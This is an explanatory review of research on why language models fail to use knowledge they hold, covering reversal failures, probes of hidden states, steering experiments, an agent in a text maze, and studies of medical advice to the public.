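GPT-3's success with facts in the prompt suggests that models use text in their prompt more flexibly than text they were trained on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. With the whole data set about the invented celebrities in its prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on that data, it scored almost zero.

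The test offered four names to choose from, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always preferred names that had been answers during training. Fine-tuning had failed to teach it the reverse connection and had also taught it this misleading preference, so a score of zero can understate what a model knows.

The prompt's advantage was smaller with made-up words, where the model had to infer, for example, that glon are less dangerous than femp from "femp are more dangerous than glon". The prompt barely helped when the documents gave only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the invented facts formed a connected system of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects. A model that has learned that eagles have wings could use that fact to connect them with birds, even if it has only read that birds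 include eagles.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them. On many tests, fine-tuning on the documents with these inferences added worked as well as putting the documents in the prompt, or better. The inferences contained no outside facts, so the original documents had already held all the necessary information, but training on them had not made it available for other questions. The experiments used a single model that is now old, though other researchers had already seen the reversal failure in several models.

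In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) base an explanation on experiments with rats. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water, but ran straight to the right place when they later needed either. The researchers argue that networks mostly lack this ability to learn things that are of no use at the time. After training on "Plato taught Aristotle", a network can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" from memory, but it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" only if the sentence is in the prompt.

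Lampinen and colleagues tested whether networks fail to learn that facts work both ways because their training data contains too few reversals. They trained a network on 20,000 invented facts and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. It still got almost none of the other 200 reversals right.

Their codebook experiment resembles the gap between defining a concept and applying it. Each codebook was a table that gave a code for each of 40 symbols. The network read the full tables but practised encoding messages with only some of the entries. It could recite a table from memory and use any entry when the table was in the prompt. Without the table, it almost always failed to encode messages with entries it had never practised.

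Putting the relevant training documents back into the prompt fixed most of the errors on both tests. However, the researchers chose those documents, and a real system would have to find them. The network also had to learn how to use these reminders. If no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, reminders raised accuracy on reversals to only about 12%. In a maze task, reminders helped, but performance stayed far lower on objects that had never been a goal than on familiar ones.

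The term "latent learning" describes what these failures have in common better than it explains how they arise. It also doesn't cover every case, since ordinary networks did fairly well on held-out facts when related facts hinted at the answer, as they often do in real text.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Training text also affects which methods a model can carry out. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on pairs of tasks with the same logic, one common on the web and one rare. Some of the tasks used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet.

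| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have remembered some of the answers from conversion tables. The second letter of a word may also be harder to recover than the first, because models receive words in chunks. The sorting result has the best control, which is sorting numbers. The researchers estimate that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways, scoring 82% and 80%.

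Unlike the studies of invented facts, this one can't prove that frequency was the cause, because nobody varied GPT-4's training text. The counts come from a public collection of web pages. But it is hard to think of another reason why a model would succeed at shifts of 1 and 3 and fail at 2.

These failures have different explanations. GPT-4 probably learned separate letter tables for the popular shifts and never learned a general method, which would mean it lacked the ability. With reverse sorting, it had a usable method and didn't apply it, since a model that can sort words alphabetically could write out the sorted list and copy it backwards.

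A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap had mostly closed in OpenAI's o1, which generates reasoning before it answers. The model scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter acronyms. The difference returned when the tasks got harder, for example when all the words to be sorted began with "i". The model also generated longer reasoning for rare cipher shifts and second-letter acronyms. Its accuracy on ciphers was 92% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 47% when it was unlikely, although the decoding procedure is the same.

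Rare words can have a similar effect on grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested familiar rules with common and very rare vocabulary in seven models without post-training. When six of them had to answer yes or no, rare words lowered average accuracy on the worst-affected rule, which concerns words like "himself", from 90.5% to 72.6%. On a rule about sentences beginning with "there", yes-or-no accuracy fell by 12 points, but a comparison of the sentences' probabilities showed a slight improvement. The rare words seem to have disrupted the models' yes-or-no judgments on that rule more than their grammar. The paper warns against treating the losses purely as failures of grammar, since a model may not know how a particular rare verb behaves.

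People depend on familiar framing too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71% on questions about cause and effect, and both they and 46 language models often made mistakes after small, seemingly arbitrary changes. Sensitivity to framing alone therefore doesn't show that a system can't reason.

### A puzzle-solver that fails the easiest puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, a case small enough to inspect completely. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each one with a standard algorithm, and wrote the starting board and the moves as a line of symbols ending in a full stop. He trained the model to continue these lines.

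The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new sliding-tile boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made several wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain them.

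Bhatia attributes this to the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so there is roughly a 72% chance that a set of a million contains no such board.

Yet the model had seen the solved position at the end of every training solution, and it stopped at the right point in nearly all of its 3,000 tests. It failed only when a puzzle began in that position. Whatever it used to recognise a finished puzzle worked after a long series of moves but not from the board alone. It may have learned to follow the algorithm's routine without representing the goal separately. Adding nearly finished boards to the training data would probably fix this particular error, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

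### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

These experiments mostly train models to imitate text. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, instead has a model attempt problems and rewards it for right answers, which a program can often check in mathematics and coding. It has produced large gains in reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

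*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. It reports that the original models can already produce the reasoning found in the answers of models trained with rewards, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as this training continues. Six popular training methods gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did add new patterns of reasoning.

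The argument turns on how many attempts each model gets. These invented figures show how training can help and narrow at once:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

A user who asks only once would much prefer the trained model, although it can no longer solve a problem that the original could solve after enough attempts. The result of training with rewards on factual questions is consistent with this, since it mostly made models more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally.

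But some of the original model's eventual successes may be lucky guesses or rest on faulty reasoning. Also, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a solution was meaningfully within the original model's range only if someone could draw enough samples to find it.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 35% of the time (0.9^10). The model could already do each step some of the time, so whether completing the proof counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

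This is one way a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, could help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to the 2025 paper, that such training can extend reasoning beyond the original model. Both conclusions can be right if the result depends on which problems the model practises and in what order.

Recent frontier results make a low ceiling on models' abilities seem unlikely. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writes that one of them, the first construction of a non-sofic group, settled one of the most important open questions in group theory. Nobody had found these solutions before, so the model must have done more than repeat solutions from its training text, but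 the results don't show which stage of training made the difference. A test would compare the model on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, but if the earlier version succeeded only once in ten billion attempts, it would be too expensive to run enough attempts to detect this.

### From invented biographies to frontier models

The mathematics also shows that it is risky to generalize from a small network's failure to all language models. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse, whatever their size. But they tested networks far smaller than today's, none of which could check a guess by reasoning before it answered.

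Results from small models may still apply to large ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier findings that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts in a similar way to large models. The reversal failure was also as complete in the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as in the 350-million-parameter version, so size alone did not fix it.

The larger difference is probably in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li's network got all its information about birthdays and companies from the biographies, and it was trained on each one hundreds of times. A frontier model's training data describes the same person in news reports, interviews and lists, often with the name before the fact in some places and after it in others, and the model can also use related facts to reach an answer. Invented facts best resemble a frontier model's real weak points when they are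 stated rarely, in one order and in similar words.

Developers can change the outcome even for those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a small model rewrite rare but important documents before training, and Lampinen and colleagues' added inferences do much the same for reversals. Two models could be trained on the same single web page about a minor band, and only one be able to answer a question about its bassist, because only that model's developer had rewritten the page.

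## Looking inside the model for knowledge its answers do not show

Allen-Zhu and Li could tell that their network had not linked a person's name to an employer because they examined its hidden states as well as its answers. Other researchers use the same method to look for the opposite case, where a model has information that does not appear in its answers.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. The model processes a text, the researchers copy the list of numbers at one layer, and the probe learns to predict a property of the text from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability:

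total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but if one had only two, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and 1 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1 and the probability 73%.

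If a probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model may not use that information, which can be left over from earlier processing. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a probe's failure shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the layer the researchers chose.

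### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Before their work on why thinking helps recall, some of the same researchers tried to measure hidden knowledge, which is knowledge in a model's internal states beyond what its output probabilities show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a list of possible answers to a question and some method of scoring them. They pair each right answer with each wrong one and define knowledge as:

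K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right? | Chance of writing it | Chance of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0% | 98.0% | 46.5% |
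| Volvo | Yes | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| BMW Group | No | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
| BMW engines | No | about 0% | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| BMW | No | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| Stellantis | No | about 0% | about 0% | 0.2% |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share in which the right answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The model's verdicts rank more pairs correctly, but "Volvo Buses" only ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. K measures only the order of the scores, so the probe gets a K of 1 for ranking all eight pairs correctly, even though it gives both right answers less than a 50% chance of being correct.

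The first two scores are external, because anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate them. The probe's score is internal. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, chosen because their answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with random sampling and once by choosing the most probable word at each step, and another model graded the answers. If a model never gave the answer in the data set, the researchers added it to that model's list of answers.

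The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every kind of question. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so if the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.

The best external score was always the model's verdict on an answer rather than its probability of writing that answer. Llama's gap is small because much of what the probe finds is already present in its verdicts. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model writes answers therefore appears when it judges them. This difference is the generator-validator gap, which researchers can measure without looking inside the model.

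The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a user could gain. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. Gemma's gap was four times as large, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%.

### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked how the probe ranked the right answer, which they had added themselves. In 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

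Luck could explain some of these cases, especially those with few wrong answers. In the Volvo example, which had four, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. But the models gave more than 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

A more serious problem is that the added answer came from a data set, while the other answers came from the model. The probe had trained on a similar contrast. Its right examples were answers that the model gave the highest probability and that matched the data set's wording, while its wrong examples were sampled with the randomness turned up. The probe could therefore have partly learned what a data set's answer looks like. To check this, the researchers could add an answer that is right for a different question, such as another author's name. If the probe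 often ranked that name first too, it would be responding to the answer's form rather than to whether it is correct.

The form of the answers probably doesn't explain everything, since many of the wrong answers are also ordinary names of people or companies. But the 9% figure depends entirely on the probe, because nothing the model wrote confirms it. By contrast, a model that recalls a fact only after thinking has at least produced the answer itself.

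### What the probe may have learned by itself

Because the probe trains on thousands of labelled examples that the model is not given, it may learn to work out an answer from information that the model holds but never combines. It may also pick up a regularity in the labels that has little to do with the property it is meant to detect. For example, a probe for grammatical categories may only be recognising individual words (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

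One safeguard, which *Excess Separability* credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does as well as the real one, the success comes from the probe's own learning. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why this control matters. When probes predicted the colour of an object from vectors taken from six models, the right colour was among their top ten predictions at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and the control probes did at least as well. When the task was to predict an object's category, the real probes scored at least 93% in two models and the controls at most 20%, so those models' vectors did contain the information.

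The text of an answer can also indicate whether it is right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text can match or beat probes on new material.

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly can take another shortcut by detecting questions that are hard for every model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. These mostly did about as well as probes on the model's own states. On factual questions that one model got right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better, but on mathematics they did no better. So a model's hidden states seem to carry some private information about which facts it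 can recall, but less than a probe's overall score suggests.

Gekhman and colleagues avoid this particular shortcut by ranking answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

### Missed hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether each one contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. In its replies, the model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%, while a probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

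AUROC and the 45.1% figure measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Like K, it depends only on the order of the scores. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flags, which also depends on how high a score must be for the model to flag a case.

Suppose a system gives three hazards scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and three harmless cases scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Every hazard outranks every harmless case, so the AUROC is 100%. If the system raises the alarm only above 0.35, it catches one hazard of the three, and its sensitivity is 33%. Subtracting the sensitivity from the AUROC would give a gap of 67 points between the system's knowledge and its behaviour, although both figures come from the same six scores. No knowledge is hidden, and a lower threshold would catch every hazard.

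Villuri and colleagues found a case where a model's answers did not show what it knew. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to judge whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model always answered "yes". A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 96.4%, but ranking the conclusions by the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" already gave 88.7%. The model was so biased towards "yes" that it gave that answer even when the conclusion did not follow. Changing only the threshold for answering "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 98.9% and the output probabilities 98.0%, so the probe added very little.

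Accuracy allows a fairer comparison for the medical messages. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model's replies were right in 70%, so the gap is about 26 points instead of 53. Some of the replies counted as errors were still good. Basu and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt presented the messages as coming from a care coordinator, so the model often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When scored with a better list of phrases, the model flagged 72.9% of the hazards. Also, 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, where a good reply might not mention a doctor at all.

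The probe may have relied largely on vocabulary and style, which would be a simpler explanation for its success. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients or notes about them. A classifier that detected only who wrote each text would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96.4% at the network's first layer, before the model had done much processing. Testing the probe only on the physician's cases would remove the difference in authorship, but the hazard cases would still contain more alarming words.

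### Trying to correct the output

If the model's hidden states contain information about hazards its answers missed, changing those states might make the answers reflect it. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose developer built in more than 33,000 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. In one, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many simpler features, to find 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held 20 of these at the level typical of hazards the model had caught. In the other two, which were versions of the same technique, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states for caught and missed hazards and added it at one layer.

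| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 hazard features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 22, high strength (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 23, very high strength (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

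Changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Oddly, switching the hazard concepts off rather than on gave the best result of the basic settings, which suggests that they had little control over the replies. The result in the last row is the most promising, since a random direction at half that strength corrected only 3 hazards and lost 9. But the researchers calculated the difference from the same cases they then tried to correct. The counts also leave out harmless messages, so they don't show whether the model was recognising hazards better or just raising more alarms.

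Basu and colleagues conclude that finding knowledge inside a model doesn't mean one can get the model to use it. That is a fair warning to anyone hoping to correct a medical system this way, but the failed attempts don't establish that the model had the knowledge. If the probe mostly detected vocabulary and style, there was little knowledge for the changes to bring out.

### An agent that walks into walls

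An agent is a model that chooses one action after another to reach a goal. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, so the task did not depend on memory.

Probes estimated where the agent took itself to be and whether it had the key. The researchers also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then compared its action with the best one available given those estimates:

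belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Suppose the probe assigns an 80% probability to the agent being in square A and 20% to it being in square B. Moving up is worth 3 from A and 0 from B, while moving left is worth 1 from A and 2 from B. Moving up has an expected value of 2.4 and moving left 1.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 1.2.

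Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the agent had to act at once and 0.27 when it could think first. The probes read the agent's position to within one square 96% of the time before it thought and 61% of the time afterward. Okcu and colleagues infer that thinking made the agent's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

The estimated values are a weak basis for this. They predicted only 29% of new moves made without thinking and 45% of those made after thinking, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. In another experiment, they trained the same method to predict the best moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 96%. The hidden states therefore held enough information to find the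 best move, but the trained method could have worked it out itself, so the agent may never have done so.

Three decisions are easier to interpret because the agent walked into a wall each time, even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. These are clear examples of unused knowledge, but three cases cannot show how common it is.

Text influenced the agent much more than changes to its hidden states did. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's thinking and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When the agent had given the action it would otherwise have taken less than a 70% chance, it switched to the suggested action every time. Even when it had given that action at least a 95% chance, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a direction associated with an action to the agent's hidden states produced that action 3.6% of the time, no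 more often than adding a random direction did. They caution that other changes to the hidden states might work better.

### One fact in six kinds of question

The studies with probes mostly test whether a fact is somewhere in a model. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) ask whether a model uses the same stored copy of a fact to answer two kinds of question about it. In a database, every query about the capital of France reads the same entry. If a language model worked that way, a fact it learned for one task should be available for any other task it could do.

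They tested this with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies of it saved during training. The researchers took 105 of these copies, called checkpoints, and asked about 230 facts in six ways: sentences to continue, gaps to fill, open questions, multiple choice, choosing the wrong option, and true-or-false statements. A fact counts as learned for a task when the model gives the right answer an average probability above 60%, after allowing for guessing. The model counts as able to do a task once it passes this test for at least a quarter of the facts. A shared store then predicts:

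fact learned for this task ≤ the later of (fact learned for any other task, model able to do this task)

Each term is a point in training. For example, the model could do multiple choice after 99,000 training steps. If it could already fill in a blank with France's capital, it should have been able to answer the multiple-choice question by then.

The fact had not appeared by the expected point in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact–task pairs that could test the prediction. The figure was 50.3% in a version with 32 billion parameters.

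The rule makes some of these failures inevitable. When the model has just passed the test for a quarter of the facts, it still fails on most of the others, including any it has already learned for another task. That would happen even with a single shared store if the model learned to handle each kind of question gradually. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model may recognise Paris in a list before it can name it. Facts learned first for multiple choice or for choosing the wrong option appeared on time in other tasks only 3 to 42% of the time, leaving aside true-or-false statements. Facts learned first for a task that required producing the answer did so 40 to 90% of the time.

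Facts appeared on time least often when the model was continuing a sentence, at only 32%. A model that knows the capital may still continue "The capital city of France is" with "one of the most visited cities", which lowers the probability of "Paris". The 47.9% figure is good evidence that learning a fact for one task often doesn't make it available for another, but weak evidence that the model stores the fact twice.

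### Switching off parts of the network

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a network that support one fact in one task. They used four OLMo and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and only facts that a model could already answer well in every task. The parts they looked at were attention heads, which carry information between words, and neurons, the individual units in the rest of each layer. They used a mask, a list with an on-off switch for every head and neuron. For France's capital as an open question, the method works like this:

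1. A program adjusts the switches over 2,500 steps, without changing the model's parameters, to find a set of components that matters for this question.
2. Switching the set off should bring the model's chance of answering "Paris" down to the level of guessing.
3. The set should also be able to restore the answer. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, then copy in the activity that these components had when the question was intact. The model should answer "Paris" again.
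4. Neither change should affect other capitals in open questions, or France's capital in other tasks.
5. The set should be as small as possible.
6. The program repeats the search for the next task, leaving out components it has already chosen for this fact.

The researchers then tested each set on wordings that the program did not use. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. Copying in the activity restored 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. The other models gave similar results.

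The search did not allow the sets of neurons to overlap. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, the neurons chosen for the same fact in two tasks still overlapped by only about 5%. This is more than the 0.4% expected by chance, so the tasks may share a small core of neurons.

### Separate stores or separate routes

These results could mean that the model stores the fact separately for each task, or that each task has its own route to one shared store. Elhelo and colleagues argue against a simple version of the shared store, in which a general mechanism for open questions reads from it. In that case, switching off the mechanism would damage every fact in open questions, and switching off the store itself would damage the fact in every task, but neither happened.

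But a route can be specific to both a fact and a task. A library might have a single book about France and a separate card catalogue for each kind of reader. If someone removes the France card from one catalogue, those readers can't find the book until the card is put back, although the book is still on the shelf and everyone else can find it. The masks could likewise be removing and restoring one task's route to a fact without changing the stored fact.

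Elhelo and colleagues reply that the distinction between a route to a fact and the fact itself doesn't affect their conclusion, because a route this specific already encodes which fact it serves. But a route can encode which fact to retrieve without containing that fact. The search would also have missed any shared store, because it penalised sets of parts whose removal affected the fact in other tasks. The result therefore shows that task-specific parts exist, but doesn't rule out shared ones.

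Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, give some reason to take separate routes seriously. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in, and separated the part of its hidden states that represented the continent from a part that reflected which country the question was about. Reversing the second part, as if the question had asked about China instead of Kenya, changed both the answer and the continent that later layers represented. This suggests that information about which fact to fetch can be separate from the fact itself. However, a Llama model showed no lasting effect of this kind in a related test.

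A more direct test would change the stored fact instead of blocking it. Researchers could change a few parameters so that the model named Lyon as the capital of France in open questions. The model would then choose Lyon in multiple choice too if both formats used the same stored fact, but would still choose Paris if each used a separate copy. The experiments on transfer between languages leave a similar question open, because a model that fails to recall a fact in a second language may lack a separate copy for that language or may only lack a way to reach a shared one.

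The difference matters less to someone trying to delete a fact, such as a private address. Under either explanation, a model that is blocked from answering one kind of question about the fact may still reveal it when asked another kind.

### Thinking with parts switched off

Thinking often recovers facts that a model can't recall directly, and Elhelo and colleagues suspected that it does so by using components that belong to other tasks. They switched off the sets of components they had found for each task and compared the model's accuracy with and without thinking. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the task's own set reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12 to 30% when it thought first. Removing the most damaging set from another task reduced accuracy by at most 8% without thinking and by 11 to 31% with it.

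We would expect this if thinking used several routes or stores. But the search chose sets that did little harm to direct answers in other tasks, and it had no such rule for answers after thinking. The low figure of 8% is therefore partly a result of the method. Thinking also involves many more words, and damage at any of them can lead to a wrong answer. Switching off random sets of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from that.

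The recovery on a task's own questions is more convincing, because the model regained answers it could no longer give directly. A model asked to choose a landmark's country from a list might first write a sentence naming the country. That would turn the multiple-choice question into a sentence to complete, a task that uses parts of the network the researchers had left on.

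## Knowledge that tests show and real use does not

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the question and included everything needed to answer it. People who consult a chatbot decide for themselves what to tell it, how much of the reply to read and how to act on it. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

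### Medical advice to the public

In the 2025 study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether medical advice from language models helps people. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what level of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

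The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, and the control group did so in 47.0%.

The transcripts show roughly where accuracy was lost. GPT-4o scored 94.7% alone but named a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, a drop of about 29 percentage points. The participants' own answers scored at least 31 points lower still.

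The first loss came partly from users leaving out relevant details, which happened in the first message of about half of 30 sampled conversations. One person acting out a case of gallstones mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The models also contributed. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

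The second loss came after the models had given the right answer. They often mentioned several possible conditions, and a user with no medical training had little basis for choosing among, say, a migraine, a tension headache and a brain bleed.

The 94.9% figure also overstates how useful the models were. Alone, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Much of the error in this decision, the one that matters most to a patient, came from the models' own lack of knowledge.

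Participants were randomly assigned to use a model or not, so the study is strong evidence that these three models did not help, but weaker evidence about why. Nobody ran the participants' incomplete descriptions through the models repeatedly, which would have shown how often the missing details caused the error and how often it came from random variation in the model's output. The participants were also acting, and a person in real pain might describe it better or worse. All three models date from 2024.

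### Questions the model doesn't ask

A doctor who hears an incomplete story asks about the rest. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the Oxford models knew enough to ask such questions but that their training never made asking a goal. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given, and that text doesn't include symptoms the patient never mentions.

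*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examines this stage directly, using four cases that each begin with a vague message. In one, a patient who is throwing up suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin shot and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The researchers ran each case twice on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the second time with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

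| | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions bearing on urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about long-term illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

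The instruction contained no facts about any of the four illnesses, so the models already knew enough to ask more questions before giving advice. But the third row shows that even with the instruction, two of the three models didn't ask the vomiting patient the question that would have revealed the diabetes. They would almost certainly have explained the danger of missed insulin if asked about it, so they seem to have had the knowledge without using it, but Hua and colleagues did not ask them.

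The study is a demonstration with four hand-picked cases. Its scoring also matched the steps in the instruction, so part of the improvement shows only that the models followed the instruction. Asking a question is also not enough if the patient never sees it. In a separate example, ChatGPT asked about major medical conditions, but only at the end of a long message about fluids and bland food.

Current products also have trouble judging urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench*, it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. When friends or family played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of its advice shifting were 11.7 times as high, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. If the advice would otherwise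 have shifted 5% of the time, that would raise the figure to about 38%, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 66%.

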